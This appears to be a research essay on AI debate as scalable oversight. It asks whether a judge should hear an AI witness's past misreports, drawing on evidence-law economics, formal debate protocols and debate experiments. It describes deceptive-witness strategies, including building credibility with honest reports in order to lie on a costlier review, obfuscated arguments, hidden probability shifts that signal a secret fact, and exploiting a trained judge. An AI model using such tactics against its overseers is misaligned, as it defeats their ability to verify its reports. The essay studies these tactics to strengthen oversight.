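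Bull and Watson apply the same reasoning to a past offence, using an arson trial in which the jury heard that the defendant had once written a bad cheque. In their simplified version, half of potential defendants have such a conviction. Of these, half have reformed and commit the new crime with probability 1/10, while the other half commit it with probability 1/2. People without a conviction commit it with probability 1/5. If the defendant doesn't commit the crime, someone else does with probability 1/5, and the defendant is still tried. These figures give the conviction a likelihood ratio of 9/7, or about 1.3, so it is relevant but weak evidence of guilt.

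Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant has reformed. Before hearing about the conviction, the jury should put the probability of guilt at 62.5%. The probability is 83% for a convicted person who has not reformed and 36% for one who has. Jurors who expect prosecutors to mention only the convictions of unreformed defendants will raise their estimate to 83% when they hear of one. If prosecutors in fact mention only the convictions of reformed defendants, the jurors should have lowered it to 36%. In Bull and Watson's own version, the prosecutor has only a noisy sign that the defendant is unreformed. The sign appears for 25% of reformed defendants, and the jury can be misled in this way once it appears for more than 55% of unreformed ones.

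They also give a general condition for when a document is safe to admit. Let q₁ be the probability that the document exists if the claim it supports is true, and q₀ the probability if the claim is false. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the corresponding probabilities that the party holding the document has private information x. If the document and the private information are independent once the truth is fixed, the document cannot mislead when

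q₁/q₀ > max p₀(x)/p₁(x)

where the maximum is over everything the party might privately know. In other words, the document must support the claim more strongly than any private information could count against it. When the document is weaker than this but still favours the claim, the jury can misread it. Bull and Watson measure the danger with a loss ratio:

L = (U* − U₋) / (U* − U₀)

U* is the jury's expected payoff if it could see directly whether the document exists, U₀ is its payoff with no document, and U₋ is the lowest payoff it could get if everyone is rational. When L is above 1, the jury could end up worse off than if it had never been able to see the document, so a court that wants to maximize the jury's lowest possible payoff should exclude the document.

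This argument for exclusion applies only when the parties might mispredict each other. If they predict each other correctly, L never exceeds 1, and excluding the document cannot improve on admitting it. Exclusion protects against the consequences of a misprediction, but a court that cared about average results might prefer to take the risk.

A challenger in a debate also has private information, such as whether a later version fixed the fault, so the judge could misread its choice to show the three misreports. Bull and Watson note that penalties for withholding evidence reduce this risk by leaving the litigant less choice. An organisation that deploys an AI witness could go further and automatically send the judge the complete record, making the challenger's choice irrelevant. Bull and Watson also show that a court should sometimes admit two documents only as a pair, when each is weak alone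 but the two are strong together. This only loosely resembles a rule that the judge may hear of misreports only along with the rest of the record, because both of their documents support the same side.

### Directing the judge's effort

Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, offer a different reason to exclude relevant evidence. In their model, the juror has correct beliefs about other people's behavior, but evaluating evidence takes effort, which the juror weighs against the benefit of a correct verdict.

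In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. All speeds from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and the juror loses 100 units for a wrong verdict. One piece of evidence shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and takes 5 units of effort to evaluate. Another shows whether it was between 10 and 50, and takes 35 units.

| Evidence evaluated | Chance of a wrong verdict | Effort | Juror's expected loss |
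|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Easy evidence only | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| Hard evidence only | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

The juror evaluates only the easy evidence, because that gives the smallest expected loss. If the court excludes the easy evidence, the juror's best choice is to evaluate the hard evidence, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30% to 10%. Society would prefer the juror to evaluate both, but the court cannot make the juror do so.

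Improving the easy evidence can make verdicts worse. If it showed only whether the speed was below 10, it would be too uninformative to rely on alone, so the juror would also evaluate the hard evidence and never err. When it also shows whether the speed was between 10 and 20, it is informative enough that the juror skips the hard evidence and errs 30% of the time.

A witness's record is usually easier to read than its code. If the judge treats the record as the easier evidence, a complete record could do more harm than a selected one, because the judge would have more reason to rely on it and skip the code. The drop in checking that Elasky and colleagues saw in some AI judges could have a similar cause, although they did not measure how much effort checking took.

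Lester and colleagues also prove that excluding evidence cannot help when all the pieces are complementary (each is more valuable in combination with the others) and evaluating one doesn't make the others harder to evaluate. Their example is a trial over whether an American defendant belongs to the Yakuza, the Japanese mafia, whose members sometimes cut off a little finger as a penance. Japanese ancestry or a missing little finger alone proves almost nothing, but together they are fairly strong evidence.

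A record of misreports could complement checking in this way. If all three of the witness's failures involved code that handles user input, the judge can use the record to decide which part of the present change to read, which makes checking more worthwhile. A bare count of failures is more likely to replace checking.

### Reputation and conduct outside the hearing

The rule about records also affects what the witness does before any debate begins. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision-maker who repeatedly relies on an informant. The informant may be a friend, who shares the decision-maker's interests, or an enemy, who has opposing ones. The decision-maker later learns whether each report was true, so a lie exposes an enemy and ends its influence. An enemy can therefore gain by telling the truth for a while and saving its lie for a more important decision.

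Suppose a deceptive witness reviews two unsafe changes for the software judge, and gains 1 unit if the judge approves the first and 10 if the judge approves the second. If the judge never hears of past misreports, the witness does best to lie both times. If the judge does hear of them and would reject a known liar's testimony, the witness does best to report the first flaw honestly and lie about the second change, so the record prevents only the smaller harm.

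The clean record also doesn't help the judge spot the lie about the second change. An honest witness would have reported the first flaw too, so the record's likelihood ratio between honest and deceptive witnesses is 1. If four in five witnesses are honest and always accurate, the rest always report a pass on the second change, and half of all changes are safe, then a pass on the second change implies an 83% probability that it is safe, and the judge approves it. If the larger job came first, the deceptive witness would lie immediately, because its credibility would be worth little to it afterwards.

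Sanchirico (2000), in *Games, Information, and Evidence Production*, asks how trials regulate conduct outside the courtroom, whereas Sobel asks when to believe an informant. Suppose driving carefully costs a driver $10, and convincing evidence of careful driving costs a careful driver $2 to produce and a careless one $14. If the court imposes a $13 fine on anyone who does not produce this evidence, the careful driver pays $2 for the evidence and the careless one pays the fine. Careful driving therefore saves $11 in court, which is more than the $10 it costs. If the evidence cost both drivers the same, neither would have a reason to be careful.

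Sanchirico later applied this approach to evidence of a person's character. As Lester and colleagues summarise the argument, incentives should preferably depend on signals that a potential wrongdoer's actions can affect. People cannot change what they did years ago, so a court that punishes them partly for their history weakens their reason to behave well now.

Demougin and Fluet express the same idea mathematically. Let x be the evidence in a case, with probability p_l(x) if the defendant took low care and p_h(x) if they took high care. Let ψ(x) be 1 if the court holds the defendant liable and 0 if not. The increase in the risk of liability from taking low care is

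Δ = Σ [p_l(x) − p_h(x)] ψ(x)

where the sum is over all possible evidence. This is largest when the court finds liability exactly where p_l(x) is greater than p_h(x). The defendant's general tendency to be careless appears nowhere in the rule, although it would affect a Bayesian estimate of whether they were careless this time.

Suppose a spot check flags 60% of an AI witness's careless reviews and 20% of its careful ones. A judge who relies on the spot check alone is 40 percentage points more likely to refuse a careless review than a careful one. Now suppose the judge also considers the witness's record and refuses any review that is more likely than not to be careless. If the record implies that 75% of this witness's reviews are careless, the judge refuses all of them, because even an unflagged review is 60% likely to be careless. If another witness's record implies only 20%, the judge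 approves even its flagged reviews, which are 43% likely to be careless. Neither witness gains anything from careful work on this occasion.

Ignoring the record makes the judge less accurate. For the first witness, the judge is wrong about whether the witness was careless 25% of the time when using the record and 35% when using the spot check alone. For the second, the figures are 20% and 24%. The judge who ignores the record does better overall only if the incentive reduces careless reviews enough to offset the lost accuracy.

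Sanchirico's argument and Sobel's model identify opposite effects on a witness's incentive to be truthful. A witness has a reason to be truthful if a misreport will count against it later. But once the misreport is on the record, the judge may stop believing the witness whatever it does, and the incentive disappears. A judge could keep some of both effects by giving old misreports less weight as the witness builds up correct reports, so that it always has some credibility to lose or regain.

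Reputation also helps only if the right audience knows about it. Richardson (2021), in *Of hired guns and ideologues*, discusses expert witnesses whom law firms know well and courts do not. An honest expert may change their mind in court, whereas a hired gun supports whoever is paying. The legal scholar Richard Posner thought career concerns would keep experts honest, but Richardson argues that law firms may have a substantial demand for hired guns. In his model, a firm hires an honest expert mainly to show the opposing firm that it is confident of winning. An organisation choosing an AI reviewer for its own code could have similar motives, and might keep using a reviewer because it has a record of often passing code.

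How a court counts past accusations can also affect their quality. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) study a court that convicts someone who probably committed at least one offence, without deciding which. Two independent accusations that are each 80% likely to be true give a 96% probability of at least one offence. But when the punishment is severe, a potential offender in their basic model commits at most one offence, so a person who sees it expects no one else to support the accusation. Because accusers also fear retaliation if the case fails, their reports become less informative and offences become more frequent. This result is relevant to an AI witness's record if the record contains contested accusations, but much less so if independent checks have established each misreport. The fear of retaliation may also have no counterpart in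 the AI setting.

### What the results assume

All of these results are theoretical. Fluet and Lanzi cite legal scholars who complain that there is little empirical evidence about how cross-examination works, and no one has measured any of the models' parameters for AI debaters.

The displacement of substantive evidence depends on the challenger caring only about the verdict, which is a fair description of a debater whose training reward is the verdict. In deployment, an organisation could also reward the challenger for each verified flaw, giving it a reason to search even when the witness's record was enough to win. Computing power might also make searching so easy that the challenger would gain little by skipping it. However, Fluet and Lanzi assume that the court knows the false-positive rate of the questioning. A judge who does not know how the challenger chose its three misreports may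 do worse than the court in their model.

Bull and Watson's argument for exclusion works only if the people involved misjudge one another. They consider such mistakes likely for jurors, who rarely meet the same kind of case twice, and less likely for professional judges. An AI judge trained on thousands of debates with the same challenger should be more like a professional judge, while a human expert called in for a single decision is more like a juror.

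In Lester and colleagues' model, nobody can require the juror to evaluate the hard evidence. An organisation that can require its judge to read the relevant code, and can confirm that the judge did so, does not need to hide the witness's record to encourage effort. Simply telling the judge to read the code may not be enough, particularly if the judge is a human who is short of time.

Sobel's model applies only if the witness values being believed in future and the judge eventually learns the truth. Systems that treat every debate as a separate game, as Irving and colleagues recommend in their argument about memory, have no reputation to protect. A deceptive system with longer-term aims might have one, but it would have less reason to protect it if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

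The incentive argument also assumes that the witness can foresee how courts will treat its record. Lester and colleagues therefore think the argument justifies fixed rules of exclusion better than case-by-case discretion. A developer could satisfy this assumption by training the witness under the rule that will later apply. But if the misreports are errors the witness cannot avoid, no evidence rule will deter them, and the judge should consider only how the record affects the verdict's accuracy and the challenger's willingness to search.

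## Cross-examination in formal debate protocols

In the economic models, a cross-examiner questions a person who has followed the trial and can adapt each answer to it. A challenger facing an AI debater can also question a copy of the debater from the moment it made a claim, before it had any information about how the claim would be attacked. Researchers designed this method to expose contradictions within a single debate, and theorists have since used it in protocols with mathematical guarantees against lying.

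### Questioning an earlier copy

*Writeup* describes work that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues did at OpenAI in late 2019. They had people debate short but tricky physics problems before judges who did not know the physics. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question, or answered it with one of their own. The team therefore imposed a structure in which each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the other side's claims. The debate then moves to one disputed objection and repeats the process, until the judge has only one narrow point to decide.

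This structure made ambiguity a more serious problem. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. If X is ambiguous, it may be true on one reading without implying Y, and imply Y on another reading that is false. The debater can switch readings depending on which claim the opponent attacks. In one of the team's examples, a dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater can count three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong.

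Cross-examination makes the debater commit to a reading:

1. The challenger picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote that text, answers in at most 200 characters.
3. The challenger may ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

The copy is not told which half of the argument the challenger will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient reading. If its answers are consistent, the challenger attacks the half that is false under that reading. Otherwise, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. In the software case, the witness might say that all external input passes through a cleaning function. The challenger could ask a copy whether "external input" includes uploaded files before revealing that uploads skip the function.

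Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught in a lie should lose. This makes impeachment decisive, but only for lies in the present debate. They warn that, in training, a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no credit for becoming somewhat more honest, and that a dishonest debater might still escape by being evasive.

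Letting the challenger choose among ten answers also creates a small selected record. If an honest debater gives a careless answer 1% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one about 10% of the time. A debater that gives an inconsistent answer 10% of the time will do so at least once in about 65% of such sets. The judge can allow for this selection because the rules limit how many answers the challenger can choose from, but no such limit applies to the three old security reviews.

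### From PSPACE to NEXP

The original debate proposal could solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It could not solve problems outside PSPACE because a computer can work out who should win a debate by trying every possible move, which takes only about as much memory as the transcript. NEXP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

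To see how cross-examination helps, suppose a computation takes a trillion steps and its memory is too large to write out in the debate. The dishonest debater states a false result. Normally, the challenger would ask for the state of the memory halfway through, decide which half contains the error, and repeat. About 40 halvings would reduce the dispute to a single step. But the debaters can describe each state only vaguely, and soon so many exact states fit the descriptions that the challenger cannot tell which half contains the error.

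With cross-examination, the challenger can ask a copy of the other debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state of the computation. If the copies answer consistently, a dishonest debater has in effect committed to the whole computation without anyone writing it down. The challenger can then find the false step, and the judge needs to read only the few bits involved in that step. If the copies answer inconsistently, repeated questions will reveal a contradiction.

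Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, because the challenger must know where the error lies in an exponentially long computation.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and colleagues came across the problem when one of their debaters, Beth, argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that water from one pipe would go further. Arguing the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not say which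 step of the argument failed.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these statements is false, but the challenger may be unable to tell which without factoring the number. If the debater splits the argument in two ten times and the challenger guesses each time, the challenger has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with the part that contains the error. Cross-examination does not help, because the copies being questioned do not know where the error is either.

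Honest arguments can also be long, so the judge cannot reject every long argument in which the challenger suspects an error but cannot find it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by limiting debate to arguments the challenger can check in full. In its simplest protocol with cross-examination, the witness writes out every step, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how much of the transcript a judge must read.

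The protocol also covers steps on which people may disagree. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The witness leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree that the study has the flaw. If the challenger disputes this, raters look at that study alone, and the witness wins if their verdicts are close enough to the prediction. An honest witness wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, and a dishonest witness defending a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest challenger. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

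The number of judgements is fixed but can still be very large. The protocol's parameter K measures how strongly small errors in individual judgements can affect the final result. With K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so the protocol is a proof of principle, not a practical procedure.

An honest witness must produce an argument in which a person could check every step. An honest challenger must be able to predict what people would think of every step. The judge only has to be right about the disputed step.

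### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol for arguments too large for the challenger to check in full. The witness, called the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. The challenger, called the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true and does not have to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

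Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a flaw so well hidden that each step looks 99% likely to be correct. If errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right is only 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. But an honest argument with 100 equally uncertain steps gets the same estimate.

The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. A summary of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explains that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an argument is unstable, the rules still discourage dishonesty, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a true claim. For stable arguments, the honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent.

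### A protocol with a dominant-strategy guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it, and the witness lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so at least a quarter of the listed papers are errors, and a challenger who checks one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If the witness had instead listed 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong entry could change the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The challenger may object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the witness then loses immediately.

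The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, the challenger gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and finds

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every B

where B is any set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. The challenger then picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If the conclusion is false, the witness's wrong answers form such a set, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The process repeats on the chosen sub-claim for d levels, and the judge then answers one small question directly.

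A single run therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that bound is 1 in 64, and 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching the claim. With 99 sub-claims at each branch, checking everything would mean answering about 970,000 questions.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question. In prover-estimator debate, each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the right reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

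An honest witness must know the right answers to its sub-claims and have an argument that is not too sensitive. The challenger must know how to calculate the weights and sample from them, but does not need to know which sub-claim is false. The judge must answer the last question correctly, and everyone must agree beforehand on how the sub-claims combine.

This protocol is a poor fit for the software case. A change is safe only if every part of it is safe, so with 1,000 functions, ρ is 1,000. If the protocol's limit on ρ is lower than this, a witness that argues function by function loses even when the code is safe. If the limit is higher, a random pick has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single unsafe function. A challenger able to examine all 1,000 functions could use doubly-efficient debate instead. For larger arguments of this kind, Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can reliably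 succeed with fewer than about ρᵈ questions if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it.

### Drift within a debate

These protocols are designed to produce correct verdicts, but a debater can pursue other aims while the verdict stays correct. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater that must show a bridge is unsafe and selects its evidence to hint that neglected maintenance was the cause. In their mathematical model, based on doubly-efficient debate, the witness reports a probability in each round and shifts it slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. A small enough shift hardly affects the witness's chance of winning, but over many rounds the transcript can reveal a great deal about the hidden fact.

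They respond by letting the challenger claim that the last W reports are biased when taken together, as well as dispute the latest report. The judge then collects new human judgements for each of those rounds and adds up the differences from what the witness reported, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Honest errors tend to cancel out, while a steady bias accumulates. With W set to 256, this check can detect the largest bias that their proof treats as harmless to the witness's chance of winning. An honest witness with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a witness with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The check requires much more work from the judge.

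This makes limited use of a debater's past conduct, because the window covers only the current debate. It also avoids some problems of a selected record, because the judge rechecks every report in the window. The paper's introduction mentions giving less weight to debaters that persistently deviate, but the protocol contains no such weights.

### Why the guarantees do not need a record

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the judge's verdict depends on the question, the messages in the present debate and any human judgements the judge asks for. The same is true in Li and colleagues' protocol and Holland and colleagues' version of debate. Barnes and colleagues' judge also decides from the present transcript. None of these rules uses a debater's conduct in earlier debates.

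The mathematical guarantees do not need information about a witness's past reliability because they hold against every possible dishonest strategy. The limit on how often a false claim succeeds is the same for a system that has lied in every earlier debate and for one that has been honest for years. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows why a record would not strengthen such a guarantee. The proof compares two situations in which the witness follows the same strategy, but the witness's claim is true in only one of them. The witness's record could also be the same in both, so it would not help the judge tell them apart.

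In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest witness with a true claim and a suitable argument always wins. This guarantee would no longer hold if the judge could reject the claim because of the witness's past misreports.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the same principle to a person reviewing a single AI system's work. The reviewer accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks, each of which has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system answers. For example, if a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks any of them, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a problem. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that estimate error rates from past cases, which are only reliable to the extent that those cases represent new ones. A witness's record has the same limitation.

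### When a record would help

The guarantees against false claims assume that an honest challenger can carry out its part and that the judge answers the final question correctly. When both conditions hold, the debate has a known chance of exposing a false claim. If either fails, the judge may have good reason to doubt a claim even after seeing no flaw in it.

Suppose the witness's record suggests that its claim is true with probability p, and the debate exposes a false claim with probability c but never discredits a true one. If no flaw appears, the probability that the claim is true is

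p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Let p be the probability, based on the witness's record, that its claim is true, and let c be the probability that the challenger exposes the claim if it is false. Assume that true claims always survive cross-examination. When c is 1, a claim that survives is certain to be true whatever the record, as long as p is above zero. When c is 0.8, the probability that a surviving claim is true is 0.98 for p = 0.9 and 0.92 for p = 0.7, so a judge with a threshold of 0.75 approves in both cases. When c is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.74, and the judge approves only with the better record. The witness's record therefore matters more when the debate is worse at exposing false claims. The challenger's record matters too because it is evidence about c, which an organisation could measure by planting known flaws and counting how many the challenger finds.

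If the judge can repeat the debate, the judge can use the witness's record to decide how many runs to hold rather than to decide the verdict. Suppose each run has an independent one in four chance of exposing a false claim, and the judge wants to be 95% sure that the claim is true. Starting from even odds, the judge needs 11 runs without a flaw. If the record supports a starting probability of 90%, the judge needs only three, and if it supports only 25%, the judge needs 15. However, a false claim has a 42% chance of surviving three runs, so a deceptive witness could build up a good record to face fewer checks.

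A witness's record is less helpful if the judge's judgement is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to human judgement that is wrong on some questions. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and the paper on doubly-efficient debate, has also warned that systematic human bias can undermine the case for debate's safety before any question about training arises. If the engineers who checked the old security reviews overlook the same kind of flaw as the judge, they will have recorded some misreports as correct. The record helps only if it draws on evidence without that bias, such as later security incidents.

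### Two copies of one model

Debate often uses two copies of the same model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage training through self-play, and Barnes and colleagues argue for cross-examination on the assumption that the debaters are copies, which lets the challenger predict how the witness will answer. But if the challenger shows that the model has often misreported, that record also applies to the challenger.

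Suppose both copies give correct reports with probability r, their errors are independent, and the witness reports that the code is safe while the challenger reports that it is unsafe. Exactly one of them is right whether or not the code is safe, so the probability of these two reports is r(1 − r) in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record gives the judge no reason to prefer either side, whether r is 0.9 or 0.6.

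The record is still informative when the copies agree. If r is 0.7 and the judge starts from even odds, two independent reports that the code is safe raise the probability to 0.84. But copies of one model are likely to share many errors. If they always make the same errors, the second report adds no information, and the probability stays at 0.70. A judge who requires a probability of at least 0.75 should approve the code in the first case and refuse in the second. This is a problem for Barnes and colleagues' rule that the judge may accept any claim on which both debaters agree.

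Separate records for each role could also help the judge, because a combined record would hide differences in accuracy between roles. A model might be right in 70% of its security reviews but in 90% of its verdicts as a challenger, perhaps because it has learned to please whoever requested the review. If the reviewer passes the code and the challenger calls it unsafe, the probability that the code is safe falls from 50% to 21%, again assuming independent errors.

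In some protocols, the challenger's honesty hardly matters. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger calculates weights and picks a sub-claim at random, without asking the judge to believe anything about the subject. More generally, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if an honest challenger needs only limited computing power, a debate can be reduced to an exchange with a single debater and keep its guarantees. The judge's side can then in effect do the challenger's work, so only the witness's record could matter.

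### Assigned sides

When a consultant, or Beth in the debate about the pipes, makes a false statement to defend an assigned answer, that statement is not evidence of dishonesty elsewhere.

Suppose an honest AI model and a deceptive one each take part in 100 debates, with sides assigned at random. Each will defend about 50 false answers. If a challenger shows the judge three of one model's false answers, the likelihood ratio between honesty and deception is 1, because both models would have produced such examples.

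Some statements in these debates could still be informative, such as a false statement by a debater assigned the right answer, or an invented quotation where the rules require real ones. If a debater persuaded judges to accept false answers in 40 of those 50 debates, a judge should also be less confident of spotting its misleading arguments, even if the model is honest when nobody assigns it a side.

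Training a model to defend assigned false answers could also conceivably make it dishonest in other settings. Li and colleagues cite research in which AI systems that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to behave dishonestly in unrelated settings, but none of these debate papers measures whether debate training has a similar effect.

A witness's lost debates are a poor measure of its misreports, even when it chooses its own answer. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest witness can lose with a true claim because its argument is too sensitive. The guarantee for doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human judgements allows an honest witness to lose up to two in five debates when its claim is true. A record compiled from debates should therefore count only reports later shown to be false.

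## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

The guarantees of formal debate protocols hold only if the judge answers the last question correctly. Experiments measure how often real judges reach the right verdict, and some also indicate whether the judges relied on evidence they could check, on one debater's rebuttal of the other, or on an impression of the speaker. None of the experiments in this section showed the judge a debater's history, so they bear on the three old security reviews only indirectly, by suggesting how a judge might use such a record and what a challenger would give up by discussing it.

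### Quotations and rebuttal

Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could trust them without trusting the debater. One round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges in debate needed only 61% as much quoted text as judges in consultancy, and were more accurate. When debate judges erred, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of cases, and the judge had ended the debate too soon in 33%. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

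*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on similar questions, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped with reading comprehension. On tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

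Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, investigated which part of a debate helps the judge. They trained a small language model to argue about the stories, used a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and tested it on 433 questions. They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| Condition | Cases the judge reads | Can the two sides reply to each other? | Accuracy |
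|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One answer only | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both answers, scored separately | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both answers, in one transcript | No | 75% |
| Debate | Both answers, in one transcript | Yes | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate appeared without either side replying to the other. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates.

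The likely reason is that the story usually offers better quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one. A judge who reads only the case for the wrong answer may find it acceptable, with nothing better to compare it to, but a judge who reads both cases can see which has more support, even if neither debater points out the other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their debaters rebutted badly or the judge ignored good rebuttals.

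Training also changed how the models argued. By the end, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in the first. The researchers then tried the speeches on a second AI judge that was not used in training. The correlation between success with one judge and success with the other was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

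### Human judges with prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could ask them questions. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

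Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The difference between the two methods was largest among judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% in debate and 55.9% in consultancy. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was 69.0% in debate and 64.3% in consultancy, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

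For mainstream judges, almost all of debate's advantage came from making those who were already right less likely to change their answer. These judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both debate and consultancy. But of those who started with the right answer, 36% abandoned it after consultancy, compared with 13% after debate.

The consultancy results also show how often a single speaker can change a judge's mind. A consultant arguing for the truth persuaded a judge who started out wrong 75% of the time, and a consultant arguing for a falsehood persuaded a judge who started out right 51% of the time. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but not by enough to make a judge's agreement a reliable sign that the consultant was right.

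Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models label the persuasion strategies. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. They pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8% of cases, and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. These labels describe what the debaters did, and the judges may have decided for other reasons.

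The speakers in the COVID-19 debates had sources to cite, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, over three turns of at most 100 words each. The experiments involved 507 people in five conditions, and about half of those in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a specific claim about American policy towards them.

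Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, but its final accuracy was also about nine points higher than the consultancy group's. More than two in five judges were still wrong after a debate.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic. A judge who hears about a witness's past misreports must make a similar inference, from one question to a related one. The judges in the experiment scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, since this score is almost the same as the score on the debated claim. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points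 better, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

### AI judges

AI judges did well in the COVID-19 experiment. After a debate, GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy, about the same as the human judges. It reached 78.5% when the experimenters told it to judge as a person with a given background and beliefs, and told the debaters what those were. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 70.7%, 19 points higher than in consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, but no human judges, on claims about climate change.

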